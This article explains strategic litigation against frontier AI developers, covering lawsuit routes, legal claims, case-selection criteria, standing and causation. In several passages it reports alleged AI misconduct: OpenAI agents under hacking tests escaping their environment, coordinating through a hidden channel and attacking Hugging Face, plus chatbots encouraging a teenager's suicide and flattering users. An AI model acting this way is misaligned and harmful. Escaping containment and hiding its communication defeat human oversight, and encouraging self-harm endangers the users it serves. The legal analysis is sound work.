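# Choosing which cases to bring against frontier AI developers

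## What strategic litigation is and who can take an AI developer to court

Strategic litigation means bringing a court case to change law, policy or conduct beyond the parties to it. Lawyers also call it impact litigation, test-case litigation or public interest litigation. Human rights campaigners have used it for decades. Since 2024, families, nonprofits and state governments in the United States have used it against the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and a growing number of lawsuits from states.

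Systemic Justice's *What makes litigation strategic* defines a case as strategic when the people bringing it aim at change, its effects reach beyond them, and it belongs to a wider strategy that includes work such as lobbying or campaigning. The Digital Freedom Fund's *AI and Digital Infrastructure Hub*, a programme for people planning AI cases, uses nearly the same definition. On this view, a judgment is only one way to succeed. For example, the Dutch military police stopped a practice of racial profiling while a court challenge to it was still pending, and the ban came later.

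A suit brought only for compensation has a simpler measure of success than a strategic one. If a family sues over a death and the company pays a confidential settlement, the lawyers have done their job. Someone bringing a strategic case might see the same settlement as a partial loss, because no judge has ruled and no internal documents have come out. Many cases have both aims. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, want damages from OpenAI, but they also want restrictions on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). A strategic case still needs a client. Public interest lawyers in US federal courts must point to a concrete injury to a particular person, as *Special Consideration for Public Interest Litigation*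 notes.

### The developers and the harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer is the company that trains it, not a business that builds a product on it. Lawyers interviewed for Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) thought the developer was the most obvious target when an AI system causes damage, but said plaintiffs might also sue the business that deployed the system, or even the company whose security failed.

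The harms at issue fall into three kinds. One is injury to users and to people whom users hurt. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five claims against OpenAI for the wrongful deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot, including those in more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

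Lawsuits also concern unauthorised action by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their offline environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). California's attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's reports to the state and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

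The remaining kind of harm is the risk of catastrophe, meaning mass death through a bioweapon or cyberattack, or a permanent loss of human control over AI. Nobody has yet suffered this harm, so plaintiffs who rely on it cite smaller past incidents and statements by the companies' own chief executives. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes very badly at one in four.

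### The routes, and who uses them

**A private suit** is a claim by an injured person, or by the family of someone who died. They can ask for damages and for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. In 2024, Tech Justice Law, a public-interest legal group, filed the first wrongful-death case against a chatbot company. It did so on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after heavy use of Character.AI, an app for conversing with artificial characters. The group's *Ensuring AI Safety* explains its approach, which is to apply old doctrines such as product liability to software. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, helps launch such suits and draws policymakers' attention to them. Its *Policy in Action* credits the Garcia case with bringing chatbots into Senate hearings on children's online safety, though the Center helped start the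 case and so has reason to rate its influence highly.

Commercial plaintiffs' firms handle many private suits, usually for a share of what the client recovers. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law together represent the Habib family and Garcia. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the firm Edelson claims credit for the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with an AI company.

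**In a class action**, a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, if a judge agrees that the group's claims are alike enough. This suits small losses spread over many people. After a breach exposed OpenAI users' names and email addresses, one Californian sued for damages and better security on behalf of those affected, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). People other than safety advocates can also bring class actions. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services proposed a nationwide class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Deaths and psychiatric injuries differ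 too much to fit a class easily. The San Francisco court has instead coordinated twelve ChatGPT cases, so that one judge manages them while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

**A nonprofit can sue in its own name** if it can show that the conduct harmed the organisation itself. LASST did this over the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. It says it had to divert staff and money from its normal work to deal with the incident. It is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, but no damages. The Berkman Klein Center's *Impact Litigation for Safe AI* (2026) describes LASST as the first impact-litigation nonprofit devoted to the safe development of AI. Before this case, LASST's work included public-records requests and briefs in other people's lawsuits.

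On November 12, 2026, the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits went much further, asking a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They too say they have diverted resources. Their lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

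**A state attorney general**, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public without an injured client. In its *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on its power to enforce consumer law and bring common-law claims in the public interest. Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, Texas has a similar suit, and California followed on November 16.

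Attorneys general can usually ask for more than private plaintiffs can. California seeks injunctions, the return of money, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. In September, Florida asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Attorneys general can also investigate before suing, as California did when it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a month before going to court.

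**A complaint to a regulator** is the cheapest route and gives the complainant the least control. Anyone can write to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, or to a state attorney general's consumer office to ask for an investigation. The complainant cannot demand damages or compel the agency to act. If the agency does act, it uses its own investigators and can seek orders and, under some laws, penalties. In Europe, data-protection regulators can fine companies directly, so a complaint there may have more effect.

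### Four kinds of claim

Whichever route plaintiffs take, they need a legal claim, and four kinds recur in the AI cases.

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that injures someone to whom the defendant owed that care. In four of the ChatGPT cases, the plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law itself counts as a failure to take reasonable care. They cite California's criminal ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. They still have to prove that the breach caused the death.

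*Product liability* makes a manufacturer answer for injuries from a defective product, in many states even if it took reasonable care. The defect may lie in the design or in a missing warning. Garcia argued that Character.AI's app was defective in this sense. The doctrine generally doesn't cover services, which is why OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the coordinated California cases. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (The National Law Review, 2026) argues that this label could decide the product liability claims in those cases.

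*Public nuisance* is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as safe roads or clean water. California argues that OpenAI's testing is a nuisance because it exposes businesses, public bodies and internet users to intrusion, and that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

*Consumer-protection law* consists mainly of state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. Arizona's attorney general alleges that OpenAI concealed design features that make ChatGPT excessively agreeable, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. Vivian Dong of LASST told MLex (2026) that a state could also compare OpenAI's published safety practices with what it actually does. California's Unfair Competition Law is broader because it also covers "unlawful"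 practices, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a breach of another statute, as LASST has done with the state's anti-hacking law. A private plaintiff under this law can win an injunction or the return of money, but not damages.

### The stages of a US civil case

A case begins with a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts, the legal claims and the remedy the plaintiff wants. The company has not yet had to prove or disclose anything. A plaintiff who fears immediate harm can ask for a temporary injunction before trial, as Florida did, but judges grant these sparingly.

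Next the defendant usually files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the claim fails even if every alleged fact is true. Character.AI and Google did so in January 2025, arguing chiefly that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. In May the federal judge, Anne Conway, dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the case proceed, including the product-liability claims (Harrison Dupré, *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*). The case took seven months to get past this stage, and Conway had decided only that the claims could proceed. OpenAI is now at the same stage in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Its lawyers argue that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

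A case that isn't dismissed moves into discovery, in which each side can obtain the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. For someone with a strategic aim, discovery may matter more than the verdict, since internal safety records can support other cases and new legislation. It is also slow and expensive. Afterwards, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

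Most US civil cases end before trial, through dismissal, withdrawal or settlement, and only around one in a hundred federal cases reaches trial. The parties in Garcia's case agreed to settle in January 2026. In March 2026, however, a jury found Instagram and YouTube liable for their design choices, in a case that chatbot plaintiffs watch closely. After a trial, the losing side can appeal, but the appeal court mostly reviews questions of law and does not hear the witnesses again.

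### Why the choice of case matters

Money limits how many cases anyone can take through these stages. A law firm paid from the award can afford a long lawsuit over a death, but it has little reason to fund one that seeks only an injunction. Those suits depend on donors or public budgets. Georgetown University's *Litigation Guide*, written for lawyers in reproductive health, lists financial barriers among the main risks of strategic litigation, along with political backlash and weak enforcement of the rulings campaigners win.

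A loss can also harm other cases. An appeal court's ruling binds the courts below it, and other judges may follow even a trial judge's ruling, which binds only the parties. Suppose the first state appeal court to decide whether a chatbot is a product hears a thinly argued case and rules that it is not. Families in that state with much better evidence would then lose the claim too. This risk already exists in San Francisco, where LASST and the Public Citizen coalition both rely on the Unfair Competition Law and both claim diverted resources as their injury. If LASST loses on that point, five developers will be able to use the ruling against the coalition.

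## The criteria proposed for choosing a case

### The aim decides which criteria count

Whether a case is worth bringing depends on what the plaintiff wants. Five aims recur in lawsuits against AI developers: compensation, a precedent, an injunction, disclosure of documents, and pressure for legislation.

Compensation is the least legally demanding goal for a case. It requires an injured client, proof that the developer caused the injury, and a defendant with money. An untested legal theory only adds risk, and a settlement can compensate the client as well as a verdict can.

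Setting a precedent requires a ruling, preferably from an appeal court. The client must therefore be willing to turn down a settlement, and few are. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), the vast majority of viable claims in tort law (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract) settle before judgment, which slows the development of new law. The Center for Humane Technology nonetheless backs its suits in the hope of rulings on product liability, AI design and the First Amendment. A group can also pursue a precedent without a client of its own. LASST follows other people's AI cases, looking for ones where an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party, might influence the judge.

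For an injunction, the harmful conduct must be continuing or likely to recur, and the plaintiff must ask for something that a judge can word precisely and check.

A plaintiff who wants documents needs a case strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but doesn't need to win at trial. The risk is that the company will offer a generous settlement just before discovery begins and the plaintiff will accept it. A lawsuit also makes the company state its position formally, which can be useful. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the suit over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed, which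 it now has to defend.

A lawsuit may create pressure for legislation with little more than a complaint and some attention. The Center for Humane Technology says seven states introduced chatbot bills in their 2025 sessions and credits high-profile suits such as those against Character.AI. The Center counts bills introduced rather than passed, and gives no way to separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of other worries about chatbots. It is also hard to isolate a lawsuit's effect on company conduct. Character.AI raised its minimum age from 13 to 18 in October 2025, which Tech Justice Law attributes to the combined effect of its own suit, later suits and investigations by state attorneys general.

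The client's aims and the organisation's come into conflict when the company offers to settle. A lawyer owes loyalty to the client, not the cause, so a client who wants to settle can end a case that a whole campaign depends on. Human-rights lawyers treat this as both an ethical and a practical problem, because the client is often vulnerable and may want something different from the organisation. Discussing aims early does not bind the client, but it makes a surprise less likely.

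### Where the criteria come from

No single author has proposed all the criteria that people apply to these cases. The closest thing to a published list for AI litigation is the Digital Freedom Fund's account of what its participants do before they file: set goals, connect the case to wider campaigns, work with affected communities, choose partners, decide where to litigate and gather evidence. *Let's take AI to Court* (Kekana and Giannopoulou, 2025) describes a retreat at which activists developed cases from countries including the Netherlands, France, Mexico and Hungary. They worked through questions on litigation planning, campaigning, communications and what to do after a judgment. Their cases concerned matters such as data centres, children's safety online and the use of AI against protesters, so the list would need adapting for a suit over the behaviour of a frontier model. The American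 groups that sue developers mostly publish principles, so readers have to infer their criteria from those.

The Center for Humane Technology describes its cases as showing tangible psychological and social harm that is typical of the industry. That implies choosing plaintiffs whose injuries are visible to the public and could happen to other people. The LessWrong essay *What I would do if I were working on AI governance* suggests, with low confidence, either a broad class of people damaged by hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, or a celebrity or politician who has been the subject of many deepfakes. A large class offers scale and a famous plaintiff offers publicity, but neither is likely to move a jury as much as a bereaved parent does.

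To choose a legal theory, Tech Justice Law first asks whether the conduct would be illegal, exploitative or dangerous if a human did it. If so, the group argues, it should not be lawful just because software did it. Ramakrishnan similarly proposes that when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, courts should let the jury infer, without further proof, that the developer was negligent. This is not yet the law, but it suggests which facts plaintiffs should look for. A chatbot that urges a user towards suicide fits both tests better than one that gives a bad answer about medication.

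Lawyers who discuss AI cases often start with Section 230, the 1996 US statute that protects online platforms from liability for content they host. If the statute does not cover a chatbot's own words, the developer loses a defence, but the plaintiff still needs a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues expected companies to seek similar protections for AI, so a case that can be brought today may later be barred.

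The Digital Freedom Fund's list includes evidence as a criterion. Evidence is a particular difficulty in cases against frontier AI developers because the developer holds the models, the logs and most of the expertise. The cost criterion comes from litigators' general experience, including the Georgetown guide for reproductive-health lawyers. Sceptics of AI litigation estimate that finding and pursuing one good case costs millions of dollars.

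The remaining criteria (civil-society backing, political consensus, a remedy a court can supervise, and the damage a loss would do) come mainly from human-rights lawyers. Tech Justice Law addressed remedies in May 2026 with its framework *Designing Technology Remedies*, which covers social media and chatbot cases.

### Lessons from human-rights and climate litigation

Human-rights lawyers have argued for decades about whether courts can change anything. Critics called courts a "hollow hope" as early as 1991. One response was to ask how each proposed case would lead to the desired change, and whether another method would work better. For instance, if the purpose is to have a court confirm a scientific consensus, one would ask whether anyone in that country seriously disputes it.

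Lawyers have often won remedies that did not change the defendant's behavior. For years, lawyers who challenged ethnic profiling by police asked courts to order diversity training, but later studies found that isolated training sessions had no effect on how officers behaved. Studies of human-rights judgments also find that defendants usually pay compensation when a court orders it, but do not necessarily change their policy. Similarly, an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay compensation for a death and leave its product unchanged. A good request for a remedy names who must act and lets an outsider check whether they did.

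Support for a case matters most after a win. In the Netherlands, the Urgenda Foundation won an order requiring the government to cut greenhouse-gas emissions faster. It then worked with 750 organisations and businesses on a list of fifty measures the government could use to comply. Without such support, an unpopular judgment can damage the court. Governments in southern Africa stripped a regional tribunal of its jurisdiction after its rulings went further than they would accept.

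The effects of a loss can last even longer. In the United States, the failed challenge to segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) made "separate but equal" constitutional law for more than fifty years. A badly chosen defendant can do similar harm. In Australia, campaigners tried to prosecute Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's foreign minister, for crimes against humanity, although her office gave her immunity. The High Court responded by barring all private prosecutions for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, before anyone had used that route against a less prominent suspect.

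The choice of court has decided the outcome of a climate suit. *Litigating Catastrophe* (Leach, 2022) compares the suits that American cities, counties and states brought against oil companies over the cost of rising seas. Most plaintiffs filed in state courts and relied only on state common law, which is law made by judges, because the Supreme Court had held in 2011 that the Clean Air Act, a federal statute, displaces federal common-law claims over carbon emissions. New York City filed in federal court. In 2021 the federal appeal court there held that federal law governed the suit and that the Clean Air Act displaced the city's claims, which ended the case. The oil companies tried to move the other suits to federal court, and four appeal courts refused. The Supreme Court then told the appeal courts to reconsider, so the state suits were still pending but at risk when Leach wrote. A plaintiff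 who sues an AI developer under state law faces the same choice of court, and a federal AI statute could make it just as decisive.

In *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation*, Dutz (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a litigator picks cases to put before a higher court, and a lower court decides later cases by a rule it learns from those rulings. In one version, each case is a point on a line, and the lower court copies the ruling in the nearest decided case.

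In an invented example, claims range from 0 (hopeless) to 10 (overwhelming). The higher court would side with plaintiffs from 6 upwards, and has already rejected a claim at 0. If a litigator brings a claim at 10 and wins, the lower court's dividing line falls halfway between the two decided claims, at 5. A win at 6 puts the line at 3, so many more plaintiffs succeed. But a litigator who misjudges the court and brings a claim at 5 will lose, and even a later win at 6 then leaves the line at 5.5. The most useful case is the weakest one that will still win, but aiming for it is dangerous when nobody knows where the threshold lies. A narrow loss also hurts later plaintiffs far more than the loss of a hopeless claim.

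Precedent is less mechanical than this because real judges give reasons and can distinguish one case from another. Developers can also choose cases, settling those they expect to lose and fighting those they expect to win, and over time the precedents will favour them.

### Threshold and weighed criteria

A threshold criterion ends a case if the plaintiff cannot meet it, however strong the case is otherwise. A weighed criterion makes a case better or worse and can be traded off against others. Several of the criteria include both kinds of requirement. For example, a plaintiff must have standing, while how sympathetic the plaintiff is can be weighed against other factors.

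| Criterion | What ends the case | What makes it better or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Nobody with standing is willing to sue | Sympathy; how typical the injury is |
| Legal theory | No recognised claim fits the facts, and no court is likely to extend one | How settled the law is |
| Evidence | Too little to allege specific facts | How much the plaintiff can prove without the company's records |
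| Immunity | An immunity or federal preemption clearly bars every claim | A partial or disputed bar |
| Remedy | The court has no power to order what the plaintiff needs | How easily a judge can supervise the order |
| Cost | Money runs out before the stage that the aim requires | Expense compared with other uses of the money |
| Civil-society backing | Nothing | Support during the case and after judgment |
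| Political consensus | Nothing | Likelihood of backlash or of helpful legislation |
| Damage from a loss | Nothing, formally | How many other claims a bad ruling would weaken |

Whether a criterion is essential can depend on the aim of the case. A family that wants compensation can do without civil-society backing, but a group that wants a statute probably can't, because someone has to draft the bill and lobby for it. A legal theory that is likely to fail is fatal to a claim for damages, but it may be tolerable to someone who hopes that a dismissal will embarrass legislators into acting. Leach thinks a court that says it has no power to help may prompt another branch of government to do so.

 

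The damage from a loss deserves special weight because the people who bear it usually have no say in whether the litigator takes the risk. A small organisation with a weak case should therefore give it more weight than its own interests suggest.

### Whether suing developers makes AI safer

The argument for suing rests on deterrence. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that a developer and its customers do not bear the harm their system does to others, and that the developer would take more care if it had to pay for that harm. He thinks liability also has an advantage over regulation because the government does not need to know which precautions work. The companies have most of the expertise, and liability gives them a reason to use it, or to wait six months for better tools.

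Nobody can sue after human extinction, or collect damages for a million deaths. To address this, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A developer whose system caused modest harm but could have caused much worse would also pay for the worse outcomes it risked. In his example, a system has a 0.01% chance of causing a million deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. That comes to 100 plus about 8,000 expected deaths. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, the extra damages would be roughly $81 billion.

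Plaintiffs can't count on such punitive damages today, because courts award them only for malice or recklessness and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation. Still, Weil's argument can help in choosing a case. Weil would have courts award the most for harms whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and by that standard an AI agent that escapes its test environment is a better candidate than a chatbot that defames someone.

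Van der Merwe and colleagues make the more modest claim that tort law is a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. They argue that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, and that companies will find it harder to capture many courts than one agency. One of their hypothetical cases in 2024 was a model that breaks out of its test environment and damages computers elsewhere, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face two years later. But they also list serious limits. Victims may never learn that an AI system was involved, cases can take years or decades, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

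Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since become more doubtful. In September 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI. By 2026 he thought it partly perverse, because it can discourage developers from investigating the risks of their own models. A company that tests for a danger and finds it creates evidence that its product causes harm and that it knew, and this knowledge exposes it to punitive damages. The same incentive affects how a company releases a model. Victims of a cyberattack will struggle to prove which model the attacker used if anyone could download it, whereas a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. The more dangerous form of release may therefore carry less risk of a lawsuit. All companies with hazardous products face such incentives, but society depends unusually heavily on AI developers to discover what their products can do.

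He also argues that liability deters less when the harm exceeds the company's assets. Suppose that a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. One disaster would cost a trillion dollars and the other five trillion, but the riskier release is more profitable. If the developer must pay regardless of fault, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule gives it somewhat more reason to be careful, since extra care might persuade a jury that it was not at fault. A developer already facing ruin might even race faster in the hope of earning enough to survive.

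One reply to the point about investigation comes from *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. Ramakrishnan accepts that a record of diligence can help in court, but it also gives the other side material to use. Regulators in several of those industries also require testing, so companies there cannot protect themselves by staying ignorant, which weakens the comparison.

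A better reply is that lawsuits bring out information as well as suppressing it. Ramakrishnan himself cites research finding that private litigators directly helped start car recalls. The early chatbot suits also contain detailed allegations about rushed testing, partly because juries award more when the conduct looks worse. Legislatures could change the incentive, for example by adding damages when a developer failed to look for a harm or did not hire independent auditors. He doubts that this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and let outsiders check.

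This disagreement affects which cases to bring. Suing a developer for failing to test, or for hiding what it found, encourages developers to investigate, but a claim built mainly on a developer's voluntary safety research may discourage other companies from doing such research. California's suit against OpenAI is a difficult example because it draws on OpenAI's own reports to the state. Where the law requires such reports, a company can't protect itself by staying silent, though it might look less hard for problems.

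Leach argues that litigation is likely to reduce catastrophic risk if no regulatory scheme addresses the risk, if the defendant creates the risk and is not trying to reduce it, and if the suit targets the underlying cause. The suits against oil companies meet all three conditions, while some wildfire suits meet none. The US Forest Service sometimes burns undergrowth deliberately to prevent larger fires, and courts are more willing to hold it liable when such a burn escapes than when it mishandles a natural fire. Leach fears that this leads to fewer preventive burns and worse wildfires. He knew of no study of the Forest Service, but studies of private landowners found that greater liability led to both fewer burns and fewer escapes.

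AI developers don't fit this scheme well, since they create the risk and also do much of the work of reducing it. The Hugging Face attack, which began as a safety test, resembles an escaped burn. If the landowner studies are a guide, suits over that attack will make companies contain their tests better but also run fewer of them. Two case studies about climate change can't show which effect is larger. A plaintiff can encourage better containment rather than less testing by challenging the poor containment and not the decision to test.

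Some effective altruists who worry about AI catastrophe have objected to funding lawsuits against AI companies. In a 2023 discussion, one warned that a case would cost millions and then settle quietly, with a confidentiality clause that removed most of the case's value as a signal. Other objections were that judges would award money rather than injunctions, and that large technology companies had already survived billion-dollar suits. Garcia's settlement in January 2026 supports part of these predictions. However, a public or nonprofit plaintiff has less reason than a bereaved family to accept money for silence, and LASST, the Public Citizen coalition and several states have since asked for injunctions. It is not yet clear whether judges will grant them.

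Another objection is that companies will come to define safety as whatever reduces their exposure to damages. A developer that faces fifty suits over conversations about suicide, and none over loss of control, will assign its safety staff to conversations. That would save lives, but it might do nothing to prevent catastrophe and could even take staff away from that work. Others feared that lawsuits would make companies more secretive and alienate sympathetic employees.

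Supporters replied that campaigners need not share every motive of the people they help. An environmental group that wants to stop a coal plant can support neighbours who object to losing their view. They also suggested that donors fund a few early cases, after which lawyers working for a share of the damages would copy the successful ones. But those lawyers would choose cases for the money, which makes the worry about distorted safety work more pressing. The most useful suggestion was to choose legal arguments that a company can best answer with steps that also lower the risk of catastrophe. Better containment of agents under test and outside audits before release would meet that standard, but a disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window would not.

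## Finding a harm and a plaintiff that a court will accept

Standing is the right to bring a claim, and usually only someone affected by the defendant's conduct has it. Federal courts apply a strict version of this rule because Article III of the US Constitution lets them decide only real "cases" and "controversies". State courts set their own rules, and some statutes let public officials sue without showing an injury. A litigator therefore has to choose the plaintiff and the court together.

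### Federal standing and *Hunt v. OpenAI*

A plaintiff in federal court must first show an injury that is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has already happened or is imminent. The plaintiff must then show causation, which at this stage means that the injury is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct. Finally, a court order must be likely to remedy the injury, which lawyers call redress. If any of the three is missing, the judge dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong.

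*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, is the fullest application of this test to a suit about AI risk. Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer, had spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to regulate AI. After his bills died, he sued OpenAI in May 2025, representing himself. He wanted the court to keep ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that OpenAI had once promised or recommended most of these measures, such as devoting 20 percent of its resources to safety research. His claims, all under state law, included defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance.

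The judge dismissed the case in September 2025 because Hunt had no standing. The Supreme Court requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending", but Hunt wrote that professional jobs in Hawaii "could face significant disruption", that the Hawaiian language "could face new challenges", and that AI systems "may" misrepresent local culture. The judge quoted these passages with the conditional words emphasised, and found that each harm depended on a long chain of further events. The complaint needed a plaintiff who had already been harmed, such as a translator in Honolulu who had lost work to ChatGPT, and better drafting alone could not have supplied one.

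The harms were also not personal to Hunt, since he had not shown that AI threatened him any differently from other people in Hawaii. He replied that he had specialised knowledge of AI safety and a record of advocacy. The judge cited a 1988 appeal ruling that a plaintiff's computer expertise was irrelevant to standing, and a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that the Sierra Club could not sue on the public's behalf just because of its long concern for the environment.

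Hunt argued that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts technical expertise and sustained involvement in an issue as grounds for standing. The judge did not decide whether he had read the state cases correctly, because the federal test applies in federal court regardless of the state's rule. If he was right, he lost on this point because he filed in federal court.

Redress was the remaining problem. OpenAI pointed out that other companies offer comparable AI systems, so an order against OpenAI alone would leave Hawaii exposed to the same risks. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody could say how much regulation would slow global warming. The judge distinguished that case because Congress had specifically authorised such challenges but not Hunt's. Anyone who sues a single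 developer over a risk that the whole industry creates will meet the same objection. They can sue several developers at once or choose a harm that one developer caused alone.

OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries risks, but this did not help Hunt's case. Federal standing rules exist to exclude grievances that the plaintiff shares with the rest of humanity, such as the danger that AI might kill everyone. Warnings of that danger from AI executives therefore do not establish standing, though advocates often treat them as their best evidence.

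The judge permanently dismissed one of the five claims because it rested on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which imposes duties on the state government, not on private companies. Hunt had until October 8, 2025 to file a new version of the other four, and the judge warned that he might not get another chance if he again failed to show standing. A federal judge in California had reached a similar result in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), dismissing a complaint about AI's risks to humanity as a set of policy grievances. That judge told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", while accepting that AI might raise grave concerns for society.

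People with a policy aim can sometimes get into federal court by claiming a small economic loss. The four subscribers who accuse AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down claim that the agreement makes their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to an Associated Press report in the *Los Angeles Times*. Yet one of them, Cheyenne Hunt, said she was suing because "we deserve real AI safety standards", according to ANI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face federal antitrust lawsuit*. A lost subscription fee is personal, and a court can order a refund. But to recover anything for that injury, someone who wants safer AI has to argue that slower AI development harmed her.

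### A death or an injury

Standing is rarely in doubt when someone has died. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court that August for negligence and wrongful death. They also claim that ChatGPT was a defective product with inadequate warnings. Their lawyers at Edelson allege that the chatbot made Adam psychologically dependent on it and then encouraged his suicide. They also allege that shortly before OpenAI released the model he used, it tried to keep users engaged by dropping a rule that required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide.

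The Raines would pass the federal test that Hunt failed, although a state court does not apply it. Their son has already died, and the loss is theirs, not Hawaii's or humanity's. They trace his death to particular conversations with one company's product, so the existence of other chatbots does not matter. A court can also award them damages. State wrongful-death laws list the relatives who may sue.

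Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Damning Year Of Legal Battles Exposes Cost Of Moving Fast* listed the suit as active in December 2025. Edelson's own list of notable results, from 2026, includes no judgment or settlement in the suit.

Strategic litigants who rely on a past injury may be unable to get an injunction in federal court, because the plaintiff must show that they are likely to be injured again. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) to a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop. He could seek damages but not an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police would probably choke him again. Bereaved parents are in much the same position. They can ask a federal judge for money, but they will struggle to get an order that changes the chatbot for other people's children. The Raines, who also want changes to ChatGPT, have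 a better chance of getting them in state court.

### When causation is the hard part

A family has standing if it can plausibly trace the death to the defendant, but to win it has to prove causation to a jury. In California the jury normally decides whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one. The conduct does not have to be the only cause.

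*The user was already at risk.* In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The first is an argument that he might have died anyway. Companies in this position can also make an older legal argument, that suicide is a person's own deliberate act and so breaks the chain between the defendant's fault and the death. American courts have traditionally accepted this, with exceptions.

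Families have two good replies. First, a person's existing illness does not excuse a company that made it worse, because a defendant takes its victims as it finds them. Second, an act does not break the chain of causation if it is what the defendant should have guarded against. A company that writes a rule about conversations on suicide has clearly foreseen them. If the Raines can prove that OpenAI removed such a rule to increase engagement, they will have evidence of both fault and foreseeability.

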